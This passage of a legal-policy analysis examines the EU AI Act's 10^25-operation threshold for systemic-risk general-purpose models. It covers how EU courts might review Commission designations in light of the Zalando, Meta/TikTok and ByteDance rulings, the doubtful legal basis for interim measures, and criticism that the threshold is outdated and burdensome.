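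The threshold is also unchanged. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans to update the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, and there has been no sign of an amendment since.

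### What the EU courts would examine

A developer can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a Commission decision. It normally has two months to sue, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision remains in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The judges can also change the amount of a fine. The five-year period for imposing a fine pauses while a case is pending, so a company cannot use up that time by suing.

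The presumption applies automatically, so a developer would need a decision to challenge, most likely the Commission's rejection of its arguments or an individual designation.

No EU court has yet reviewed either kind of decision. The best guidance comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. It lets the Commission designate a platform as "very large", which brings extra duties, once the platform has 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Zalando v Commission* (September 2025), the General Court upheld the designation of Zalando, a German online fashion retailer.

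Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, and the law covers only the sale of the other merchants' goods. The company had reported about 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated from the other merchants' share of sales. The court ruled that the Commission could count all of them because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods. Similarly, a developer's argument that part of its computation had gone into a failed experiment or a different model would probably fail without records that separate the operations.

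Zalando also argued that the rules for counting users were too unclear. The Commission could have set a counting method in a delegated act but had not done so. The court rejected this argument too. EU judges accept some doubt about how a rule applies if a company can work out the consequences with reasonable care and professional advice. A similar challenge to the AI Act's threshold would be weaker, because the Act states the number and the Commission has published guidelines on how to count operations.

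*Zalando* is less helpful to the Commission when it defends an individual designation under Annex XIII. The retailer knew the limit was 45 million users, but a developer below 10^25 operations cannot calculate whether its model is "equivalent". But EU judges usually give the Commission considerable latitude in complex technical assessments, so a developer would do better to challenge the Commission's reasons or procedure than its technical judgment. The July 2026 regulation's detailed rules on written replies and access to documents apply to proceedings for fines, so a developer facing designation would have to rely mostly on the general right under EU law to be heard before an adverse decision.

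An earlier case suggests that rebutting the presumption in court would be hard. The AI Act borrows much of its wording on rebuttal from the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In 2024 the General Court rejected an attempt by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to rebut that law's similar presumption. The Commission, however, had agreed not to designate Gmail and Outlook, even though they met the numerical thresholds. A developer's best chance is therefore probably to persuade the Commission at the start.

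A week after the *Zalando* ruling, Meta and TikTok won cases about the annual fee that very large platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on the number of users, and the Commission had set out its method of counting them in the decisions setting each company's fee. The General Court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation and that the Digital Services Act required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

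These rulings may matter more for AI than *Zalando* does. The Commission could not change the 10^25 threshold through guidelines, or apply a new general threshold by writing it into one company's designation. It has put its rules for counting operations in guidelines, although Article 53 of the AI Act allows it to set measurement methods by delegated act. A developer could object if the Commission treated those guidelines as binding. The Commission would answer that Article 53, like the rule on counting users in Zalando's case, permits a delegated act but does not require one.

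The power to order interim measures looks more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Digital Services Act expressly grants the Commission such a power, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no equivalent for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission wrote the power into an implementing regulation, which is supposed to settle how a law is carried out. A developer whose launch the Commission blocked could argue that only the legislature can create such a power. The Commission could reply that the AI Act already lets it restrict or withdraw models, so acting early is only a matter of procedure. That reply seems weak, because the developer would lose its launch before the Commission had established an infringement.

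Like Hesai in the United States, Zalando waited more than two years for its ruling, and then said it would appeal.

### Slowness, computation and burden

Bertuzzi's complaint that the threshold is out of date is hard to dispute. The Commission has had the power to change it for more than two years and has received advice from its own Joint Research Centre. The Commission's defenders can say that developers need a stable number to plan training runs, and that the Commission can deal with an urgent case through individual designation. Both points are fair, but the second is less convincing because the Commission has not designated a model.

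The reliance on computation drew criticism after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models in early 2025 that performed almost as well as the leading American ones. Its published figures for V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1, imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, pointed out that the Commission could lower the threshold to recognise that developers can now do more with less computation, or raise it to reduce the number of models covered. Neither change would make computation a better guide to capability. Individual designation would work better for a model like V3, provided that the AI Office can test models it has not been told about.

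France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in 2025, and experts including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission has tried to address complaints about cost by giving clearer instructions. CNA's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* describes the July 2025 guidelines as partly a response to companies' criticism. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI but left those on general-purpose models on schedule, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

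The burden on the largest developers seems tolerable. They already test their models, and Virkkunen's figure of about ten companies suggests that the AI Office is concentrating on the frontier. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The complaint is more serious for a company whose model has just passed 10^25 operations and is far from the frontier. It must carry out all the duties while the Commission considers its objection, and the Commission has no deadline for a decision. A time limit of two or three months would help such a company more than further guidelines.
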